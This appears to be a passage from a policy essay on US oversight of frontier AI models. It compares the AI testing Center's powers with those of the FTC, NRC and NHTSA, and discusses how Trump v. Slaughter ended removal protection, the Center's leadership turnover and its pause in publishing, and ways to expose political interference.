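This answer is probably enough to uphold the order itself, since nobody doubts that the Attorney General can sue a state. But the government still has to win each case. One of its main theories is that a state may not regulate business across the whole country. The Supreme Court narrowed that theory in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California ban on selling meat from pigs kept in small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. Free speech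 may be a better argument against laws on what a model must say, but it would not defeat every requirement to test a model or report an accident. Companies have to obey a state's AI law until a judge blocks it or the state legislature repeals it.

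## How these bodies compare with independent regulators

People often call an agency "independent" without specifying what it is independent of. A November 2026 story carried by ABC News, for example, called the Center "an independent division of the Commerce Department", although it answers to a Secretary whom the President can dismiss. It matters whether Congress has let a body order companies to change what they do and, separately, whether the President can dismiss its head for any reason or only for causes listed in a statute, a limit lawyers call removal protection.

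| | President can dismiss the head at will | Congress limited dismissal to stated causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Can order companies to change what they do** | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| **Cannot** | The Center | National Transportation Safety Board |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for cars and can order recalls, but the President can dismiss its administrator for any reason. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it can only recommend changes. Its statute allows the President to dismiss members only for cause.

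Most people use "independent regulator" to mean an agency that has power over companies and whose leaders the president can't fire without cause. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* struck down that protection from removal at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and left it in serious doubt at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The FTC therefore no longer fits the usual meaning, and the NRC may not either, though both kept their powers over companies.

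### The powers compared

The section numbers below refer to the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. The sections for the FTC are in title 15, those for the NRC are in title 42, and those for NHTSA are in title 49.

| Power | The Center | FTC | NRC | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | §§ 46(b), 57b-1 | § 2201(c) | § 30166 |
| Enter and inspect | No | Documents only, § 49 | § 2201(o) | § 30166 |
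| Make binding rules | No | § 57a | § 2201(b), (i) | § 30111 |
| License a product in advance | No | No | §§ 2131–2133 | No |
| Fine | No | § 45(l), (m), through a court | § 2282 | § 30165 |
| Order a recall or halt | No | §§ 45(b), 53(b) | § 2236 | §§ 30118–30120 |
| Publish findings | Yes, as NIST research | § 46(f) | § 5848 | § 32302 |

**Demanding information.** Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can make companies answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent 6(b) orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, whose chatbots people use as companions. The companies had to explain how they check for harm before and after release, approve the chatbots' characters, and share user data, according to the FTC's text of the order. All three commissioners then in office voted to send the orders. Nine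 months later the resulting report was still "forthcoming", according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, while no federal official has a comparable right to enter an AI laboratory. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the reactor's steel lid. An NRC inspection team found that the operator had missed warning signs for years. The plant stayed shut for two years.

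**Rulemaking.** In August 2024 the FTC banned fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated reviews attributed to nonexistent customers. The process took 21 months, which is quick for a rule under 15 U.S.C. § 57a. NIST can publish a standard in less time, but compliance is voluntary.

Of the four, only the NRC can keep a product out of use until the agency approves it. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for licenses for two new reactors in March 2008 and got them in February 2012. The reactors entered commercial service in 2023 and 2024. Carmakers certify their own vehicles without prior approval, and NHTSA tests some of the vehicles after they go on sale.

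**Fines.** The largest of the recent FTC judgments listed by the Supreme Court was against Amazon, which agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion, including refunds, over how it enrolled people in Prime. That case rested on a specific statute about online subscriptions. The FTC usually can't get a fine for a first offense under its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It must first win an order against the company, and can seek penalties only if the company then violates that order. NHTSA's fines can be small. In 2024, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

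NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the face recognition algorithms it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

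**Publishing.** In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC (2025) released a staff report on these investments a year later, three days before Trump took office. The NRC has less choice about what to publish, because Congress requires it to report serious incidents every year. The Center can publish test results, but no statute requires it to.

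Even agencies with strong powers are often slow, and they do much of their work after a product is on the market. Tesla's recall came more than two years after NHTSA began investigating. A similar delay would be too long for AI models that developers replace every few months, unless the agency could also act before release.

### If a developer refuses to hand over a dangerous model

Suppose two former employees of an AI developer say its newly finished model can help a beginner design a pathogen. The developer plans to release the model in 42 days and refuses to show it to anyone in government.

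#### The Center

If a developer refuses the Center's request for access before a release, the Center can warn other agencies and ask again. After the release, it can test the public version, which might take a week or two, but only with the developer's safeguards in place.

#### The trade commission

The FTC's path is longer but has some force behind it:

1. Its lawyers look for a violation of consumer law. If the developer has advertised its models as carefully tested for biological risks, that may be deceptive. A danger to the public that no customer was misled about is harder to fit into the statute.
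2. On about day 10, a commissioner signs a civil investigative demand, which is a kind of subpoena. The FTC voted in 2023 to authorize such demands in AI investigations for ten years, so it doesn't need a new vote.
3. The developer has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to cancel or narrow the demand. The FTC's rules then give it 40 days to answer. That brings the case to day 70, four weeks after the planned release.
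4. If the developer still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand. That can take months, and longer if the developer appeals.

The demand can cover test results, internal messages and testimony. It might also cover the model itself, but the FTC has no laboratory for testing pathogens and would probably need the Center's help.

If the FTC already has good evidence of a violation, it can skip most of this process and ask a judge to block the release temporarily, which can happen within days. But the evidence is hard to get because the developer holds most of it.

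The FTC's investigation of AI companies took a few months to get from its opening to the first reported demands, with no sign that the companies were resisting. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reported that the investigation also covered METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi's *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic,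 Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to question top executives.

#### A licensing regulator

No US regulator licenses AI models. If Congress gave one powers like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, a developer that refused to have its model tested couldn't get a license, and so couldn't lawfully release the model. The regulator wouldn't have to prove the model dangerous, because the developer would have to show that it was safe enough.

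If the developer released the model anyway, the regulator could order an immediate halt. In March 1987, for example, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

Requiring a license before release would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant waited four years for their license, which is longer than most AI models stay in use. A release license also would not restrict the developer's own use of a model before release, unless Congress wrote the statute to cover that use too.

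#### The export office

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could immediately send an AI developer a letter requiring a license before any foreign person gets access to a model. When Anthropic received such a letter in June 2026, it shut off two models the same day. The bureau can also subpoena records under section 4820 of title 50 of the U.S. Code.

The letter would not directly prohibit a release to Americans alone, but it works because few companies can reliably separate American users from foreign ones. It would not give the government the model, and it would be harder to use against a developer who planned to publish the weights, because export rules generally exempt published technology.

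The quickest tool depends on a legal theory about exports that no court has tested, and the tool that best fits the problem doesn't exist yet. Officials would probably use several tools at once and hope the developer gave in.

### How the Supreme Court ended removal protection at the FTC

The Constitution's only provision for removing executive officials is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a postmaster, the Supreme Court ruled that the President may dismiss them without the Senate's consent.

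In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative Republican on the FTC, and had reason to think he had the power to do so. Roosevelt wanted a commissioner who would support the New Deal, and Humphrey had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". But the FTC's statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had not accused him of any of these. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary.

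In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because it investigated and reported for Congress and gave the courts expert help, so its members did not have to answer to the President. Within weeks, the House added the same protection from removal to its bill for the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress went on to create dozens of similar agencies.

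The Supreme Court's 1935 decision protecting FTC commissioners from removal at will remained in force after the Court moved away from its reasoning. By 1988 the Court had acknowledged that the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree". In 2020 it struck down the removal protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but left the protections for multimember commissions in place.

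#### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities", which is not one of the statute's causes for removal. Slaughter sued, and a trial judge ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold and took the case.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. He reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the name of the United States, so its commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. He added that if anything was left of *Humphrey's Executor*,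 "we overrule it".

Roberts left some questions open:

- **The Federal Reserve.** He treated the central bank as a possible exception because it follows in the tradition of the early Banks of the United States. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection of its governors, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). By five votes to four, it let Lisa Cook, a governor Trump had tried to dismiss, keep her job while her case continues, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported.
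- **Specialized courts.** The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, which sit outside the regular judiciary.
- **Bodies without executive power.** Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information.
- **Lower officials.** The Court did not directly address officials whom agency heads appoint, or ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that parts of the opinion were "exceptionally broad" and might reach them too.

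The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but NRC commissioners' protection from removal seems unlikely to survive. The NRC makes rules, grants licenses and fines companies, which Roberts considers executive power. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing a statutory cause.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that Congress had given these agencies so much power only because it believed they would be independent. She called the decision a "bait and switch" and pointed out that the President now gets power Congress never voted to give him. This is a strong point about fairness to Congress. The majority answered that relying on an unconstitutional arrangement for a long time did not give Congress a right to it.

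### The February 2025 order on independent agencies

Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, on February 18, 2025, before the ruling and a month before he fired Slaughter. The order gives instructions to the independent commissions, which Biden's AI order had only encouraged to act.

Since 1981, executive agencies have had to send important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, and the office can send them back for changes. The main change in Trump's executive order was to extend this requirement to "so-called independent agencies", which must now submit "all proposed and final significant regulatory actions" before publishing them, according to the text in the Federal Register. The order also requires these agencies to align their legal interpretations, spending and priorities with the White House's, as Latham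 & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Asserting Greater Control Over Independent Agencies* (2025) explains. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates and other monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks, according to RegReport's *Trump, in executive order, asserts control over all agencies* (2025).

If the FTC wanted to require AI companies to publish their safety tests, its commissioners would have to send the draft rule to the White House budget office before asking for public comments. If the office objected, the commissioners could in theory publish the draft anyway, since the statute gives the commission the power to make rules. Before June 2026 they could have expected to keep their jobs if they did this, but the President can now dismiss them immediately.

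The order's review of rules does not cover every decision to investigate or sue a company. But the requirement to follow the White House's priorities covers more of an agency's work, and the power to dismiss affects all of it. The FTC already seems to have followed White House direction on AI. In December 2025 Trump told its chairman to explain how the ban on deceptive practices applies to state laws on AI output. The commission's apparent response came on July 1, 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

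The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump executive order puts independent agencies on a leash* supports White House review of independent commissions' rules because commissions such as the FTC had been able to issue costly ones without it. That is a reasonable argument for having someone check the costs, but it does not explain why the White House should also control how a commission interprets its own statute.

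### How much independence is left

A commission is still harder for the President to control than a single administrator. The Senate has to confirm its members, and by law no more than three of the FTC's five may come from one party. Commissioners must also follow the rulemaking procedures Congress set, and courts can overturn a rule that lacks good reasons. The President can't use the FTC to license AI models, because no statute gives the commission that power.

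These limits are weaker than they look. The party rule caps the number of seats one party can hold but doesn't guarantee the other party any. After the March 2025 firings, the FTC had no Democrats, and only Republicans voted on the chatbot orders that September.

Congress could strengthen the independence that commissions still have. The Congressional Research Service suggested requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote, so that a majority would need support from the other party. The President could still fire the members who disagreed, but the commission could not then act until the Senate confirmed replacements. This would help restrain a President who wanted to misuse a commission, but it would be a bad design for a commission that had to stop a dangerous model within a day.

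Congress would find it harder to take back powers than to grant them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the Court's majority, noted that a President would probably veto a bill that reduced his new authority, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to undo what it once did by a simple majority.

Congress may still be able to protect an AI body's leaders from removal by the President under the exception for bodies without executive power. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can serve Congress. A body that tested models with their developers' consent and reported to Congress might therefore qualify. If it could also fine a developer or block a release, the protection would almost certainly fail. It is unclear whether a body with only subpoena power would qualify.

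### The case for independence

The best argument for independence is that a President who controls every regulator can trade favors across them. For example, the FTC confirmed its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic the day after their leaders met Trump and signed the September accord. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson soon became a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, which handles the accord. No public evidence suggests that the White House has steered the investigation, but the companies and the public have to wonder whether pleasing one office will help with the other.

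Gorsuch's warning is more persuasive because he voted for the result. He wrote that a business the White House dislikes might fend off one agency, but asked whether it could survive several working together. As an example of political pressure from a commission, he cited the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who in 2025 objected to a late-night host's remarks and hinted that there would be more work for his agency if broadcasters did not act.

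Another argument for independent regulators is that their policies are steadier. A commissioner with a seven-year term can plan past the next election, while the White House can quickly reverse its AI policy. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for large training runs in September 2024, and the rule was effectively abandoned four months later. The contrast is limited, though. Sotomayor herself wrote that the FTC's priorities changed with each administration from Bush to Biden, even while its members were protected from removal.

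The argument from expertise is weaker still, because protecting someone's job doesn't make them an expert. Reformers designed these commissions a century ago for neutral specialists, but Humphrey got his seat after losing a race for the Senate. Gorsuch cited a historian who found that Humphrey's main qualifications were party loyalty and ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. Pay, hiring rules and interesting work probably matter more than job protection, and the Center has attracted respected researchers without any.

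### The case for presidential control

Roberts's central argument was that if one elected person is responsible for how the laws are carried out, voters know whom to blame when things go wrong. He also argued that protecting officials from the President makes them more dependent on Congress, which controls their budgets, so it does not take them out of politics. He quoted a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, to make this point.

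Voters can hold a President accountable more easily for a decision they know about, such as letting a dangerous model onto the market, than for a classified threshold or an unpublished review. They also vote on the economy, wars and much else, so an election is an imprecise way to punish a bad decision about AI testing.

A better argument for the executive bodies is that they can act faster. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models with one letter, while the FTC's chatbot study had produced no report after nine months. When an emergency requires action within hours, a President who can call the Secretary of Commerce has a clear advantage over five commissioners who have to vote.

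For ordinary rules, it is less clear that presidential control saves time. The NRC took eight years to finish its main safety rule in response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and its majority dropped a requirement to prepare for newly estimated floods and earthquakes. But NHTSA, which the President controls, was slow too. A 2008 law required the government to set a standard for rear visibility in cars by 2011. NHTSA issued the rule requiring backup cameras in 2014, after a draft had spent a long time under White House review. Legal procedures, industry opposition and the difficulty of the subject delay both kinds of agency.

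A President can also draw on secret intelligence and coordinate several departments. That matters for AI, since the NSA may know how foreign hackers are using a model. But a regulator can use such intelligence even if the President does not control dismissals there. The NRC has handled nuclear secrets for half a century, and Congress could give another commission's staff similar access to classified information.

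### Capture by industry

Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, a problem economists call capture. In late 2001, for example, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The commissioners' protection from removal did not prevent this. In 2005 the NRC fined the owner $5.45 million, mostly for running the reactor while leaking coolant corroded its lid.

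The Federal Aviation Administration, an executive regulator, did no better with Boeing. It let the company's own employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Removal protection seems to have little effect on regulatory capture. More useful protections include budgets that do not depend on industry's goodwill, limits on staff moving between the agency and the companies, and inspectors who can examine the companies directly. Capture is more likely than usual in AI because the companies hold the models and most of the computing power, and employ many of the people who understand the models.

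In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh respond to both problems. They expect *Slaughter* to weaken neutral oversight by federal agencies, so they propose moving the testing outside government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies, which would pay through an opt-in fee. A developer could then no longer choose the auditor most likely to approve its model. But if the clearinghouse can discipline auditors or bind companies, it probably exercises executive power, and the President could dismiss its head as well.

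## Presidential control over the bodies and how long they last

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 along with dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda. This canceled instructions that officials had not yet carried out, but left finished work in place, since a guideline, contract or office remains until someone with authority over it ends it. So three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told three advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

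### What the revocation ended and what survived it

| Part of Biden's program | Support apart from the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council | None | Ended at once |
| Energy Department tools for testing weapons risks | The department's general research powers | The instruction lapsed, though laboratory scientists continued some of the work |
| Reports on very large training runs | Defense Production Act, but no final rule | Commerce dropped the proposed rule |
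| AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland Security Act | The acting Secretary ended its memberships |
| US AI Safety Institute | Secretary of Commerce's decision | Kept, then renamed |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | The agreements themselves | Stayed in force and were later renegotiated |
| Chief AI officers | Statutes on agencies' use of AI | OMB kept the officers and rewrote their rules |
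| National AI Research Resource pilot | National Science Foundation's research budget | Continued, and is becoming permanent |

Legal support allowed a program to survive but did not guarantee that it would. The Homeland Security board and the reporting rule both rested on statutes, and both ended because the new officials did not want them. The institute rested only on a Secretary's decision, but it survived because the next Secretary found a use for it. Congress had more influence over the chief AI officers because a statute required OMB to issue some replacement for Biden's memorandum, though OMB could have dropped the officers.

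A President may also leave a predecessor's order in place while it is useful. Six days before he left office, Biden signed an order on building AI data centers on federal land. Trump kept it for six months, then revoked it in his own order on data center permits.

The Trump administration later rebuilt some of what it had ended. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force took over coordinating AI policy, which had been the job of Biden's AI council. The June 2026 review of cyber-capable models again gives the government early information about frontier models. Officials can test the model itself if the company agrees, whereas Biden's rule would have required companies to answer written questions.

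Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed Lutnick's renaming of the Safety Institute in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who saw the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Carson said the remaining challenge was to give the Center enough resources and authority. He was largely right about the mission, but the Center's leadership proved much less stable.

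### The Center's changes of leadership

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. That same month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, including many at the institute, which was only fifteen months old. Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two in a job and have few rights to appeal a dismissal. NIST dismissed only dozens of people that spring, but the threat gave researchers with offers from AI companies a reason to leave.

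In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the Center, but he was out within days. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into his tenure, partly out of hostility toward Anthropic, which was then fighting the Defense Department over military use of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, instead reported, based on unnamed sources, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when Commerce picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction".

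These accounts may describe the same few days, since a new director can start work before the paperwork is finished. They differ more on who made the decision and why, and no official has said publicly that Anthropic was the reason. The department could have had a good reason to hesitate, because the Center tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and Burns might have had to stay out of some decisions. But Commerce presumably knew where he had worked when it chose him.

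His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. Commerce confirmed his departure but gave no reason, and a Trump spokesperson declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). Commerce said it would announce a new director in the coming weeks. In the meantime, Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only in June, also became the Center's acting director. He still held the acting post in November.

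No statute sets qualifications or a fixed term for the Center's director, so Commerce could replace Burns without giving a reason and leave the post empty for months. Paul Christiano's presence as head of AI safety probably helped keep the technical work going. But an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to argue for the Center in disputes with other agencies.

### The missing web page and the halt in publication

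In May 2026, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the Center's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, Transformer reported. The removal did not cancel the agreements, and Microsoft had published its own description of its agreement, but the public lost an official source of information that no statute requires the government to disclose.

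On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's June 2 order. The Journal named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the Center already did.

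The White House did not publicly confirm or deny the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. The Journal reported that officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a model's overall scores.

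On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the Center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the Center's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's larger role in cybersecurity but wanted the agency and the Center to work together.

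Three weeks later, on July 17, the Center resumed publishing with its assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). It followed with reports on Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. Either officials had lifted the pause for Chinese models or they had never meant it to cover them. NIST's list of the Center's publications also includes the October guidance on AI incidents and the November draft on measuring uplift, so a November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, overstated the case when it reported that the Center "has stopped publishing its research".

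The list shows no separate report on an American model since December 2024, when the Center was still the Safety Institute, so this gap began well before the reported instruction in June. The Center named American models when it compared them with Chinese ones. In the text of the Kimi K3 report, however, UK AISI and CAISI referred to the strongest American systems only as a group. They wrote that the two best, which they left unnamed, had completed the simulated company attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

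### White House officials take a larger role

On October 12, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the Center to the White House. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. The Information did not name the three officials, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the Center's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

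Perhaps more importantly, a senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said in the same story that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the Center six months earlier, which would have been around April. Budd's letter offers some on-the-record support for this, since he addressed his request about the Center's publications to those two men and only copied Lutnick, whose department houses the Center.

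In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office under an informal arrangement. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. Neither their account nor The Information's shows that the three officials had changed jobs. The administration has not published an order or memorandum on the arrangement, so it is unclear who can now approve a test or withhold a result.

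Trump probably could have made this change openly, since the Center belongs to an executive department. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress and the public to examine, because nobody has to write down who is responsible for what.

### Would White House control help or harm the Center?

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the Center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy on such powerful technology. Others argued that being closer to Trump could make the Center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

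| Work | June 2025 to early June 2026 | Mid-June to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Continued, including before release | Still continuing in July, according to two unnamed sources |
| Separate public reports on American models | None | None |
| Public reports on Chinese models | Three | Three |
| Findings on Chinese political narratives | Published for DeepSeek and another Chinese model in 2025 | Not among the main findings on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
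| Guidance on testing and security | Published | Published |

CAISI published as many reports on Chinese models in the six months after the reported halt as in the year before it. The reports were not obviously slanted against China. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

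The strongest evidence that the Center's scope has narrowed concerns political content. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that, in the Center's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. On August 13, 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the party, asked Lutnick why the Center had stopped publishing such findings. He also asked about its lack of a permanent leader (Khanna, 2026).

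Dropping those findings does not fit the theory that the White House wants to protect American AI companies, since the comparison made the companies' models look good. Officials might have wanted to avoid offending China, or a small staff might have spent its time on cyber tests instead. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

The critics' fear is much harder to test for American models, because most of the Center's work on them has never been public. No public evidence shows that anyone changed a finding, but if an official softened a report before the White House saw it, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. Britain's quick public report on Mythos shows that a government tester can publish findings on an American model, but the Center published no comparable report, even before the instruction in June.

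Industry pressure also does not fully explain the halt. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI had called for a stronger Center only a week earlier. A company might still want a strong tester to report failures privately rather than publish them. White House control could hurt companies as well as protect them. Officials who dislike a developer could publicize its failed tests and withhold similar results for its competitors. The dispute over Burns makes this a real risk, though there is no sign that the Center has treated Anthropic's models unfairly.

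Supporters of the move are right that influence over AI policy depends heavily on access to the White House. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he did not directly oversee AI testing. A Center director who regularly attended White House meetings might have helped officials judge how serious the reported weakness was.

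If Kratsios and Cairncross did begin helping to manage the Center around April, their involvement did not quickly bring it influence. In the following months, the Center lost two directors, stopped publishing for several weeks and had only a minor part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Its yearly allocation, which only Congress can raise, had not grown by November.

The complaint about coordination is fair too, but an odd reason to move the Center's leaders. The export control office, which acted without an interagency review in June, is separate from the Center. Moving three testers to the White House would give the President's advisers better technical advice, but it would not make the export office consult anyone before sending another letter.

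The White House could get most of the benefit by including the Center's director in its meetings while leaving control over tests and publication with NIST. It could also require a written record whenever an official asks for a change to a finding. Neither step would interfere with coordination, if that is the aim.

### Safeguards that need no new law

The President can dismiss the leaders of a body like the Center, but several existing laws and practices limit political interference with it. They mostly help people discover interference after it happens.

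Any member of Congress can write to an agency, and Budd and Khanna used letters to put questions about the Center on the public record. Budd, a Republican, wrote almost seven weeks before Khanna, a Democrat. The Center resumed publishing three weeks after Budd's letter, but there is no evidence that the letter was the reason. Khanna asked the administration to explain why the Center omitted political narratives from its later reports, and it has not publicly done so.

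A committee can go further and issue a subpoena, but the majority party usually controls that power. In an August 6 letter about a different research program, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) asked Kratsios for a briefing within eight days but told him that, as the minority, they could not compel him to testify. They suspected that his office had influenced the National Science Foundation's failure to spend appropriated money while finding funds for its own priorities. A request from a member of the President's party may carry more weight, because the White House needs that member's vote.

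Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request agency records and sue if the agency refuses. Agencies may withhold classified material, companies' trade secrets and some internal advice. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the government's framework for testing AI models and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

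The nonprofit can still ask a judge to decide whether the office had legal grounds to refuse. Such a lawsuit can force officials to explain why they are keeping a document secret, but it may take years. The developer may have replaced the model several times by the time a judge orders the release of a test result.

Moving the Center's officials could make their records harder to get, depending on where they go. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the President's personal staff, such as the chief of staff's office. It does cover Kratsios's science office, and Cairncross's office has been handling requests under it, so at least some of the officials' records should still be available if they move to either of those offices.

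Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and misconduct inside their own departments. The Commerce Department's inspector general could demand drafts of an evaluation and find out whether someone changed its conclusions, which no outside researcher could do. The inspector general could report the interference to Congress but could not order the Center to publish the original.

Early in his second term, Trump fired many inspectors general. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research group, counted 17 who were Senate-confirmed and called the firings illegal. A President must normally give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason before firing an inspector general. In September 2025 a federal judge agreed that Trump had broken the law, but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued. Their offices lost 16.6 percent of their staff between January 2025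 and early 2026, according to *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). No inspector general appears to have published a review of the Center's leadership changes or its halt in publication.

Civil service rules generally require managers to have a work-related reason to dismiss career employees who have finished probation, and those employees can appeal. This could protect an evaluator who refuses to change a score. The rules did little for NIST's probationary employees in 2025. That March, a federal judge ordered Commerce and other departments to take back many of the probationary workers they had dismissed, but an appeals court put the order on hold in April, and Commerce dismissed many of its probationary workers again.

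Trump's 2026 order weakens these protections for career employees whose posts influence policy. It is unclear whether the order covers any of the Center's jobs. Even an evaluator with full protection has no right to publish a report that a superior wants to keep inside the government.

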